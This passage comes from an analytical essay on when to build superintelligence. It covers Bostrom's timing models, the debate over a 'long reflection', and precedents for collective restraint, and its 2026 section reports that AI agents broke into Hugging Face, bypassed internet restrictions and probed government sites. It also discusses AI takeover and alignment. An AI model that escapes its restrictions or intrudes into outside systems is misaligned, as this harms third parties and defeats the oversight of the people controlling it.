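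His next model is therefore about when to launch. It resembles Binder's, but it counts years of life and uses a hazard of 2.5 per cent a year, to match the 40 years the average person has left. The table gives some of the results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the last column, each year of life counts for about 3 per cent less than the year before.

| Risk if launched today | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Best wait with 3% discounting |
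|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

It pays to wait longest when the starting risk is high and research progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting gains little if progress is slow and needn't last long if it is fast. Discounting lengthens many waits because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life more than the value of the next few decades. This effect weakens or reverses if life after the launch would be better as well as longer. When Bostrom assumes it would be twice as good and keeps the 3 per cent discounting, someone facing a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year should again launch at once.

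He also tries a version in which each additional year adds less to the value of a life, as it probably does for people who would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying now. This makes little difference. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 8.4 years, when the launch still has a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom's model assumes that everyone has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, and this simplification matters more than these refinements. At that rate, about 200 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would die next year, more than three times as many as actually do. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die several decades from now, so they lose less by waiting a few years than the model implies. The true death rate is about 0.76 per cent a year and would rise slowly as the present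 population aged. If Bostrom's formula uses 0.76 per cent instead, the best wait for a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year increases from eight months to roughly ten years.

Averages also hide a conflict of interest between young and old. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would bring, so she risks almost nothing by waiting another decade. Someone of 85 will probably not live that long. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy giving priority to the worst off would therefore bring the date forward. He also considers the contrary view that nobody gains much from living past about 70, which would favour the young and a later date. He thinks this view is appealing because of the illness and loneliness of old age today, which superintelligence might cure.

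### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress steadily. Until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have it, they can examine it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects them to learn quickly at first, then more slowly as they solve the easier problems.

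In the main scenarios of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available and 25 per cent a year for the next year, which roughly halves it. It then falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that. The best pauses reported here come from two of the paper's scenarios, both of which use the 5 per cent figure. In the second, the risk also falls by 5 per cent a year before AGI arrives.

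| Risk at the outset | AGI is available now | AGI is ten years away |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |

The same few numbers recur because the best moment to launch is often the end of one of Bostrom's periods, at 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. The model gives a good reason to pause for as long as learning is fast, but it can't be used to predict how long that will be, because Bostrom chose the lengths of the periods himself. If fast learning lasted five years, the recommended pauses would often be longer.

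Bostrom then also lets the decision-maker shorten the period before AGI. If AGI is ten years away by default and the risk is 20 per cent, the best plan is to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because a year of waiting improves safety more once AGI has been developed than it does beforehand.

The model assumes that people who hurry to AGI will get the same burst of learning when they reach it as people who go slowly. In practice, those who hurry might reach AGI before anyone has built the tools to examine it, and they might be unable to stop. Bostrom admits that the leading AI developers are at most a few months ahead of their rivals, which might allow a pause of 3.6 months but hardly one of 1.3 years. He expects a pause to help most at this late stage, but lists many ways a badly managed one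 could backfire.

So far the decision-maker has known how high the risk is. In another model, she thinks the starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent. Each time research cuts the risk by another 20 per cent, she runs a pass-or-fail test on the system and uses the result to decide whether to launch or keep working. If AGI is available now, she waits 1.4 years on average when the risk started at 1 per cent and 8.9 years when it started at 99 per cent, though she never learns which it was.

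Compared with the best fixed date, testing delays the average launch in that scenario from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another scenario, where research goes faster in the middle years, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Testing increases expected utility by about 3 or 4 per cent in both scenarios. This fits Good's theorem that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average, and it shows that information can be worth having even when it shortens the wait. Bostrom stresses that tests have this value only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

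Better medicine would favour a longer pause because fewer people would die while waiting. Suppose the death rate fell to that of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI was available, even without a launch. With a starting risk of 80 per cent, the best pause would rise from 6.3 to 18 years at the 3 per cent discount rate, and to about 34 years at a lower rate. If near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause would fall to 2.6 years. People who want more time for reflection therefore have a reason to support research on ageing and work against pandemics and war.

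### What the critics attack

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom left out future generations, considered existing people's well-being instead of their preferences, and wrote nothing about consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anybody builds superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which he admits would amount to a ban. He calls the passage in which Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations to later work a kind of "deniability clause", and insists that Bostrom take responsibility for what he chose to study first.

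In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit made a similar point about preferences. Ordinary people want their children to be happy, don't want the world to end, and may want to live in a world they can understand. A social planner who adds up healthy years of life ignores these preferences, whereas a surgeon would ask the patient. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the risks can inform a patient's choice without replacing it, and that people love their parents as well as their children, which favours an earlier date.

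How much such preferences matter depends on their strength. Suppose that existing people value humanity's survival after their own deaths as much as *Y* extra years of their own lives, and that humanity would certainly survive without superintelligence. The condition in the simplest model then becomes

(1 − x) × (1,400 + Y) > 40 + Y.

If Y is 40, the acceptable risk falls only from 97 to 94 per cent. Y has to be about 1,400 for it to fall to 49 per cent. But if superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, a Y of 40 cuts the acceptable risk from 33 to 20 per cent. The objection about preferences is therefore strong against someone who expects modest medical gains, but much weaker against someone who expects people to live for a thousand years.

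The evidence on how strong these preferences are is mixed. One commenter argued that governments care a lot about people not yet born, since they plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on the living. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked plainly, did not find extinction uniquely bad. More of them did after being asked to think about the long-term consequences. If reflection changes people's answers, that is a reason to give them time to reflect before asking for their consent.

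The model's treatment of risk is another problem. Bostrom notes that his figure for the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. In his simplest model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Almost everyone would refuse to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should think a 97 per cent chance of extinction even worse, because survivors of the killing could at least rebuild. Killing people on purpose may be worse than exposing them to a risk, but the model leaves out that distinction.

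Bostrom told his critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one member of an imagined parliament of moral theories. He also thinks it's worth working out what each theory would recommend.

### If future generations count

The parties in such a parliament would disagree sharply. For the 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, someone who counts only existing people should wait between eight months and about ten years, depending on which death rate she uses. Someone who counts future generations equally cares much more about extinction than about individual deaths, and the hazard of extinction is far lower than the death rate. She should wait 29 years if that hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and 51 years if it is 0.01 per cent.

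Even if the only loss from waiting were unused resources, at a billionth of the value at stake each year, the decision-maker should wait only about 160 years. By then the risk would be down to about one in 100 million, so waiting longer would gain almost nothing. Bostrom's 10 million years is the longest delay she should accept to reduce the risk by one percentage point, and good research would achieve that reduction much sooner.

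Slow progress widens the gap between the wait that is best for existing people and the wait that is best when future generations count. If research cuts a 20 per cent risk by only 0.1 per cent of its remaining level each year, existing people do best in Bostrom's model by launching superintelligence at once. With an annual extinction hazard of 0.01 per cent, someone who counts future generations should wait almost 800 years. Few people alive today would see the result, and most people who lived during the wait would die of conditions that superintelligence might have cured.

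*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces this kind of patience to Bostrom's 2003 essay, and rejects the claim that AI's potential to cause extinction means it needs its own framework. Defenders of patience can reply that the timing rule would apply equally to any other technology with the same risks. But their conclusion depends heavily on how to count people who may never exist, a question in population ethics that an information-gathering phase would study. People would need a provisional answer before they could decide how long to study the question.

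A compromise may be easier to reach than it looks. If learning is fastest just after AGI becomes available, people on both sides have reason to pause for that period, and would disagree mainly about how long to extend the pause.

### Millennia of reflection, or a few years

The people who proposed the long reflection had far longer periods in mind. In the passages that MichaelA collects, the suggested length ranges from hundreds or thousands of years (a summary of MacAskill's 2018 interview) to tens of thousands (the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda) to "a million years or something" (another MacAskill interview). MacAskill considers even a million years very little time, because the Earth should stay habitable for at least half a billion years and stars will shine for trillions. He compares the long reflection to the time a person spends thinking about her values before committing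 to a career.

The comparison measures delay by the time and resources it uses up, which is reasonable only after the hazard has fallen almost to zero, as MacAskill says it must. Binder's rule gives an idea of how low it has to be. If reflection would raise the chance of choosing a good path from 50 to 90 per cent, it is better than choosing at once only if civilisation has more than a 5/9 chance (about 56 per cent) of surviving until the reflection ends.

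| Length of the reflection | Highest hazard at which it beats choosing at once |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5.7% a year |
| 1,000 years | 5.7% a century |
| 10,000 years | 0.6% a century |
| 1 million years | 0.006% a century |

If existential risk is one in six per century, as Ord estimates, humanity would do better to choose now than to reflect for a thousand years, but a ten-year reflection would easily be worth the risk. The case for a long reflection is therefore much stronger if AI can make it short.

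*For A Deep Reflection* concedes that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years of reflection, but argues that such a long pause would be unnecessary and suggests that a few years might be enough. It relies on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can do intellectual work, falling computing costs and better systems will let people buy enormous amounts of it quickly. A commenter replied that reflection would still move at human speed because AI systems combine existing ideas well but don't think creatively. That objection is about current systems, while the essay is about later ones.

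A more lasting limit is that people have to take part. If the results of a reflection depend on what people come to value, they need time to follow the arguments, talk to one another and change their minds. If AI could do 90 per cent of a thousand-year reflection a thousand times faster, but the rest had to go at human speed, the whole reflection would still take about 100 years. If AI could speed up 99 per cent, it would take about 11. Christiano imagined biological humans deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps as long as a generation, but doubted whether they would have that much time.

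A reflection on this scale would come after people had built superintelligence, or something close to it, so it could not help them decide whether to build it. But by then delay might do much less harm. If the launch had gone well, medicine would have stopped most of the 170,000 daily deaths, and better defences might have reduced the risk of extinction. The strongest reason for haste would then no longer apply to choices such as settling the galaxy, and people might be able to spend centuries thinking about them without the harm that such a long delay would do now.

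## Whether choices can be kept open

If humanity gets safely through the arrival of superintelligence, it might be able to spend centuries deciding whether to settle the galaxy, but only if nobody launches a fleet in the meantime. Suppose ten groups could each launch one, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of going ahead alone. The chance that all ten are still waiting after a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. For an even chance that all ten wait that long, each group's yearly chance of launching would have to be below 0.07 per cent.

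Premise 5 is that people can hold the choice open without taking an equally irreversible step. Holding it open for a century would require someone to persuade or stop all ten groups, and a power strong enough to do that might be impossible to remove later. MacAskill calls this the *lock-in paradox*. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he accepts that people must lock in some institutions and ideas to avoid a more thorough lock-in of values. He expects that without any restraint on competition, the ideologies best at building military power and eliminating rivals would eventually suppress the rest.

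### Hanson's case against a long reflection

Robin Hanson criticized the long reflection in October 2021 on the grounds that irreversible change is ordinary. People make many small choices that resemble their neighbours' choices, and within a few decades these add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. No country ever decided to build its suburbs around the car, for example, but going back would now mean rebuilding them. A reflection that had to prevent all irreversible change would need to prevent this kind too, for centuries. Hanson thinks that would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few exceptional dangers such as nuclear war or pandemics, and that it would amount to world government.

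He also thinks such a regime might never end. People who grew up in a static world of discussion about values would get used to it, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it. Suppose 50 blocs vote once a decade, all must agree, and each has an 80 per cent chance of voting to end the reflection. If their votes are independent, all 50 will vote to end it about once in 70,000 votes, so the regime would last about 700,000 years on average, with a large majority usually against it.

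With a two-thirds rule, the same blocs would have about a 99 per cent chance of ending the reflection at the first vote. Careful drafting can therefore fix the veto problem. Drafting helps less if people's attitudes change, because a population that has come to love the reflection will keep it under any voting rule.

In his review of MacAskill's book, Hanson worries that regulating competition would reduce the variety of values. He accepts that competition itself may make values converge in the long run, but he expects this to happen much faster if central organisations or global mobs gain the power to regulate competition. He suspects that many people want such regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear that these would lose an open contest. Hanson acknowledges that MacAskill is less sure of present values, and both want more experiments with policies and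 institutions. They disagree about whether a power able to protect such experiments would keep allowing them.

### Stocker and the order of events

Ord's plan puts security before reflection. Felix Stocker objected in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (August 2020) that people can't reach security without making the choices they were supposed to reflect on. To eliminate the risk of nuclear war, for example, they might need a global government, or a single dominant state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. MacAskill hopes that people with enhanced intelligence would take part in the reflection, but whether to enhance people is one of the questions it should answer. Another is whether to lengthen lives greatly, which Stocker thinks may be the only way to sustain the project. Otherwise 500 generations would have to give up benefits for the sake of people further from them in time than we are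 from the builders of the pyramids.

The nuclear example is overstated. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, and rival states made most of those cuts without a world government. But Ord's argument requires the risk to stay low for centuries, and the remaining warheads could still kill hundreds of millions of people. The EA Forum encyclopedia's more moderate conclusion from Stocker's and Hanson's criticisms is that reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open conflict so often that it may make no sense to treat them as separate stages, with one taking priority over the other.

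Stocker also expects that a race to reach the galaxy will end any reflection early. A group that would gain more by getting there first than by waiting has a selfish reason to go. He argues that once everyone knows this, they also know the reflection will never finish. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could keep it going.

Whether inspections could keep every group waiting depends on how the gains from waiting and from breaking ranks compare. Suppose a finished reflection is worth 100 to each group, breaking ranks is worth 50, and waiting while another group breaks ranks is worth nothing. A group should then wait if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that all the others will. With ten groups, each 95 per cent likely to wait, that chance is 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63, so they should all wait. With fifteen, it is 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49, so none should. If inspections raised confidence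 in each group to 99 per cent, almost 70 groups could wait for one another. Inspections might therefore be enough where Stocker expects force to be needed, provided that every group gains more from waiting together than from breaking ranks. If breaking ranks were worth 120, a group would do better to break ranks even if it were certain that all the others would wait.

Trust also becomes harder to sustain as the wait gets longer. If a group has about a 0.5 per cent chance each year of abandoning the wait, it is about 95 per cent likely to keep waiting for ten years. For the group to be as likely to keep waiting for 10,000 years, that yearly chance would have to be about 0.0005 per cent.

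Stocker thinks the strongest objection to his view is that the reflection might be short. He cites estimates that all human thought so far took about 10³⁶ operations and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second. If moral philosophy needed only more computation, such a machine might finish in days. But people would have to build it first, and they could make a disastrous choice before it was ready. He also doubts that more computation is all moral philosophy needs, or that there is a single best way of life to find. Athens and Sparta, for example, each achieved goods that the other's institutions ruled out.

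### Whether isolation would make people think worse

Another objection is that a long reflection would mean stagnation, and that people in a stagnant society would reason badly. Hunters with false beliefs about animals go hungry, and firms that misjudge their customers lose money. But ideas can also spread because they are fun to believe, signal loyalty or make doubters ashamed. If a reflection removed war, growth and expansion, it would remove much of the practical penalty for error, while ideas would still spread for these other reasons. Without growth, one person's gain would also tend to be another's loss, so people would put more effort into politics and use moral arguments against each other.

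MacAskill hopes that migration would provide some of the missing evidence, since people tend to move to societies they think are better. But a society might be pleasant only because it lived off its neighbours. He also suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the others. The country that attracted the most migrants might then have to turn them away, leaving less evidence about where people wanted to live.

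Practical pressure is better at correcting beliefs about what works than beliefs about what is right. Sugar planters in the Caribbean faced plenty of competition, and for two centuries owning slaves helped them succeed in it. The objection is still serious for a reflection that needs accurate forecasts and good habits of reasoning. Stocker adds that philosophers might defend the society that supported them, as Aristotle did. If a civilisation had created and destroyed trillions of conscious AI systems to reach the point where it could reflect, its thinkers might be slow to conclude that those systems mattered.

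Critics offer Japan as a historical example. In the 1630s its rulers banned their subjects from travelling abroad and began to restrict foreign trade to a few places, and this isolation lasted more than two centuries. Japanese scholars still made discoveries during this time. In 1683 the mathematician Seki Takakazu described determinants, a basic tool of algebra, about ten years before Leibniz. But Japan fell far behind in steam power and artillery, and its rulers began to open the country after four American warships arrived in 1853. A world regime that made the same mistake would have no outside rival to reveal it, which supports Hanson's fear that such a regime could last for ever.

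### Restricting only a few actions

Ord's long reflection would postpone only bold steps that might lock in large parts of the future. In passages from *The Precipice* that MichaelA quotes in replies to a sceptical reader, Ord says that life and progress in most areas would continue, and he compares the period to the Renaissance, which lasted for centuries and included many kinds of work. For existential security, he would prefer only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

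His guiding principle is to minimise lock-in, but he admits that protecting humanity's future means locking in a few constraints. He would make these hard to overturn but not permanent, like the rules in many constitutions. People could delay access to a dangerous option, or require a large supermajority before anyone used it. Even human extinction would remain possible in principle, in case later people somehow discovered that it was right, but nobody could easily cause it by accident.

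This answers Hanson's complaint about stopping everything, but if governments restrict only a few actions, ordinary change will continue and some of it will be irreversible. A defender of premise 5 can accept irreversible changes that leave people able to correct the results, as the Industrial Revolution did, but not small, voluntary steps that take that power away, as gradually handing work over to AI systems might. A short list of forbidden actions would miss these steps, and governments enforcing a list long enough to cover them would start to resemble Hanson's world government.

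Even a ban on a single action, such as launching probes at close to the speed of light, can require broader surveillance as industry grows. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes at least 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, roughly two days of the world's present electricity output. Nobody could divert that much unnoticed today. Once industry had spread through the solar system, the amount would be trivial, and enforcers might have to watch every large source of energy between Mercury and Neptune. A narrow ban is therefore easiest to enforce before people have much reason to break it.

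Dividing the enforcing power would make it harder to abuse. If a single agency has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the wrong hands, so does the whole system. If there are three agencies, any two must agree before anyone acts, and the risks are independent, the chance that two or more fall is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The same calculation applies to negligence. If each of the three agencies has a 10 per cent chance of failing to act when it should, two or more will fail only 2.8 per cent of the time. The benefit shrinks if the agencies depend on the same AI supplier, or if one country secretly influences two of them. There is no benefit in the case Hanson described, where everyone gradually comes to prefer the regime, because all three agencies would then agree to keep it.

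MacAskill's more recent aim, viatopia, doesn't require a standstill either. Many of the conditions Forethought lists for it, such as scientific knowledge and gains from trade, would improve through ordinary change. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) goes further, arguing that people who care about the far future have underestimated free markets governed by democracies that fix market failures. On this view, choosing the right institutions may matter more than imagining the best final state. Such institutions would preserve more variety than a central council of reflection. But democracies usually fix a market failure after it has hurt people, and once a fleet has left, they might have no way to fix it. Keeping liberal institutions for ever would itself be a lock-in, though people could still change a great deal else.

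### Separating deliberation from competition

Paul Christiano, who put the loss from delay at a billionth of the value per year, has proposed a way for groups to think slowly while they remain rivals. He distinguishes *deliberation*, in which people work out what they want, learn about the world and settle disagreements, from *competition*, in which they make money, campaign, advertise and fight. He worries that competition distorts deliberation by pushing people to rely on whichever AI system is available first and to adopt whichever ideas spread best. Pausing competition while rivals think would require halting even economic growth that might later give one of them an advantage. Christiano would instead let competition continue and try to stop its pressures from shaping what people decide.

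Suppose Alice and Bob each own half of a region. The scheme would have four steps:

1. each of them hands over investing, defence and, if necessary, fighting to AI systems;
2. the systems keep them safe and shield them from the effects of the competition;
3. Alice and Bob take as long as they need to decide what they want;
4. each then tells the systems how to use whatever they have accumulated.

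Alice would lose nothing by thinking slowly, because her systems could compete without being given her final aims. This is true only if AI systems reliably do what their owners intend. If Alice's systems had goals of their own, she would be competing with them as well as with Bob. Her systems must also be about as good as Bob's. If his half grew 3 per cent a year faster than hers, her share would fall from 50 to 36 per cent in 20 years. During very rapid growth, with a gap of 30 per cent a year, it would fall to about half a per cent over the same period.

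Christiano points out that persuasion is part of both deliberation and competition. Alice needs to hear Bob's arguments in order to think well, but he might use the conversation to manipulate her, and each would then have a motive to become cleverer faster than the other. They could deliberate apart, but they might then find it hard to trust each other when they met again. Competition could also ruin their bargaining, because a clear winner would no longer need an agreement, as could happen with countries negotiating to share power after AGI. One of Christiano's suggestions, which he calls weird, is that they agree early not to look at the result of the competition until they have made a deal.

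He shares some of the critics' worry about stagnation. Competition usually reduces the influence of a community with absurd beliefs, but under his scheme the community would keep its whole share and might spend it on something nobody really wants. He suggests keeping some safe forms of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

Under the proposal, probes could leave at once and claim star systems, as long as they left the resources unused and followed instructions that arrived centuries later. People could put off deciding how to use the stars, but the division of ownership might be permanent, and everyone would have to trust the probes to wait. Christiano expects strong global coordination before anyone colonises space, but he isn't sure it would last long enough for biological humans to finish deliberating.

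### Antarctica and recombinant DNA

Twelve governments used a similar idea in the Antarctic Treaty. Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica in the 1950s, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine troops at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party coming ashore. In December 1959 the seven claimants signed the treaty with five other countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, which recognised none of the claims.

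The Antarctic Treaty leaves existing territorial claims unsettled and forbids new or larger ones while it is in force. Nothing a country does there during that time can legally strengthen or weaken a claim, so a government gains no legal advantage by building more bases than its rivals. The treaty also bans military manoeuvres, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. The governments with a vote under the treaty may inspect one another's stations at any time, but no police force enforces the rules. The freeze on claims took effect in 1961 and has no end date. Since 1991, any government with a vote could have called a conference to review the treaty, and none has.

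The claimants have still tried to improve their positions. In late 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its base at Hope Bay, where in January 1978 she gave birth to the first person known to have been born on the Antarctic mainland. But the freeze on claims has held for 65 years, through much of the Cold War and a war between two of the claimants over the Falkland Islands. Governments gave up little by holding back, because nobody could make much money from the land. When mining began to look possible, they negotiated a convention to regulate it. Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining instead. Nobody knows whether the ban would survive the discovery of something very valuable.

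Biologists organised a much shorter pause without a treaty. By 1974 they could make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and some feared that they might create a dangerous microbe. In July, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

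The pause depended on scientists' concern for their reputations and their need for public grants, and as far as anyone knows, laboratories respected it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab, and a few experiments would stay off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as experience revealed no unusual danger.

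This was a small information-gathering phase, and it ended because people had worked out how to proceed. Conditions were favourable because few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public money, and the industry hardly existed. Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter, did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976. In 1977, a university team racing to clone the gene for rat insulin used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet approved.

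### AI companies in 2026

AI companies have much more to lose by waiting. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026). As in Stocker's race, the company was willing to wait only if waiting would not let a rival overtake it.

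Companies did stop some work later that year, after accidents. During a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days after that run restarted, OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

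In late September OpenAI announced a broader halt to training and tool use by its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) attributes the halt to an agent that bypassed its internet restrictions on 20 September. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) instead cites incidents over the summer, and reports that OpenAI would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI alone would decide when it had met that condition. Its rivals did not stop, and on 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most advanced line according to *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (9to5Google, September 2026).

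Some industry leaders wanted to slow down together. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and on 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, September 2026). This is the easiest step, because a company can admit evaluators whether or not its rivals do. It could also help with the other two, because rivals that agree to slow down need a way to check that the others are doing so.

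On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). No court can enforce it. The three measures might reveal a danger sooner, but they don't limit how fast a company trains its next model. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, October 2026), but the appointment doesn't commit any company to wait.

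The AI pauses of 2026 are evidence that a company will stop for a few weeks when its own systems have just caused harm, but poor evidence that several companies would stop together for years while their systems seemed safe and profitable. The Antarctic freeze is better evidence for collective restraint, and it counts against the claim that restraint always needs a world government. However, the governments that agreed to it could see one another's bases and had little to gain by cheating. A star fleet might be just as visible while industry remained on Earth, but the gains from launching first could be enormous. The freeze has also lasted only 65 years, less than 1 per cent of the 10,000 years that MacAskill had in mind.

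## What to settle before superintelligence and what to leave until after

If the leading AI companies won't hold back for long, people may have only a few years before superintelligence arrives, too little time to settle every question about the long-run path. On one view, the only problem that needs work now is *alignment*, which means making AI systems that reliably pursue what their overseers intend. An unaligned superintelligence would take control, so nobody would get to act on the answers to the other questions, whereas an aligned one would find those answers better and faster than people can. This view therefore favors *deferral* on the other questions, which means leaving them for a later decider, here one advised by superintelligence.

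AI systems could eventually do research much faster than people can. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that once AI systems do as much research as all human researchers, their research effort will keep growing at least 25-fold a year. At that rate, they would do ten years' worth of human research in about 13 months, and another ninety years' worth in the next eight or nine months. If a problem can be solved by thinking alone, work done on it today might save them very little time.

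In *AMA*, Toby Ord's 2020 question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum, a participant asked how a long reflection could fit with aligned AI. The participant suggested that aligned AI would leave people little to reflect on and would speed up whatever reflection remained, so the reflection would not be long. Unlike the deferrers, the participant thought people would need to finish most of their reflection on values *before* they built such a system.

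Which of them is right depends on what the overseers intend. If they tell the system to fill the galaxy with happy lives, they need to do the moral philosophy first. If they tell it to help people think and to accept correction, most of the philosophy can wait. Alignment as defined above covers both cases, so solving alignment doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the system to reflect.

Let *a* be the chance that superintelligence is aligned, and *g* the chance that things go well if it is. The chance of a good future is then *a* × *g*. Deferrers treat *g* as almost 1. Suppose instead that *a* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.5. Raising *a* by one percentage point would add 0.5 points to the chance of a good future, while raising *g* by one point would add 0.8. People who are optimistic about alignment therefore have more reason to work on raising *g* than on raising *a*, unless *g* is much harder to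 raise.

### Problems that come before the help

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think that g could be well below 1. Some problems will arrive before AI can solve them. For example, a small group might use AI systems of intermediate ability to seize a company or a country. Superintelligence could not restore the balance of power afterwards, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since a takeover is easier with the help of people who already have some power. AI that can flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods may also appear before AI that can help govern it.

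Some opportunities also close early. The precedents governments are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how large a drone army each country later builds. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last important one had by then lasted almost 60 years. That durability is a reason to get involved early, but also to fear a bad agreement.

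Other opportunities close because the work takes years. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for several years, so those in charge when superintelligence arrives will often have taken office well before. Officials may also need years of study to understand the advice they receive. Inventing arms control measures can be slow too. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to have fewer nuclear-capable bombers, and that somebody eventually thought of sawing them in half where the other side's spy planes could see. He says people come up with such ideas only after thinking about a problem for a long time. Superintelligence might think of them in a minute, but a government would still have to persuade its own generals to accept them.

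### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reaches superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 per cent chance of having all of it. Once a country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

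To see how the room for a deal shrinks, suppose a country values a share *s* of the world's resources at √*s*, so each extra unit matters less than the last. A country with a chance *p* of winning everything values the race at *p*, so it will accept any guaranteed share above *p*².

| Each country's estimate of its own chance of winning | Smallest shares they would accept | Share left to bargain over |
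|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 25% and 25% | 50% |
| 90% and 10% | 81% and 1% | 18% |
| 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% | None |
| 75% and 75% | 56% and 56% | None, since they want 112% between them |

News about who is ahead can therefore prevent a deal that would have benefited both countries. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only a single decider. The last row shows that overconfidence on both sides prevents a deal just as effectively, so an honest exchange of information could sometimes help.

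In the model, the argument fails if a country values twice the share twice as highly, as it might if it wanted to spread its ideology over as much of the universe as possible. It would then demand a share equal to its chance of winning, and the two countries would gain nothing from a deal except avoiding the race. The winner could also break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI might help countries make credible commitments, but concede that this is very hard.

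### Changing the help itself

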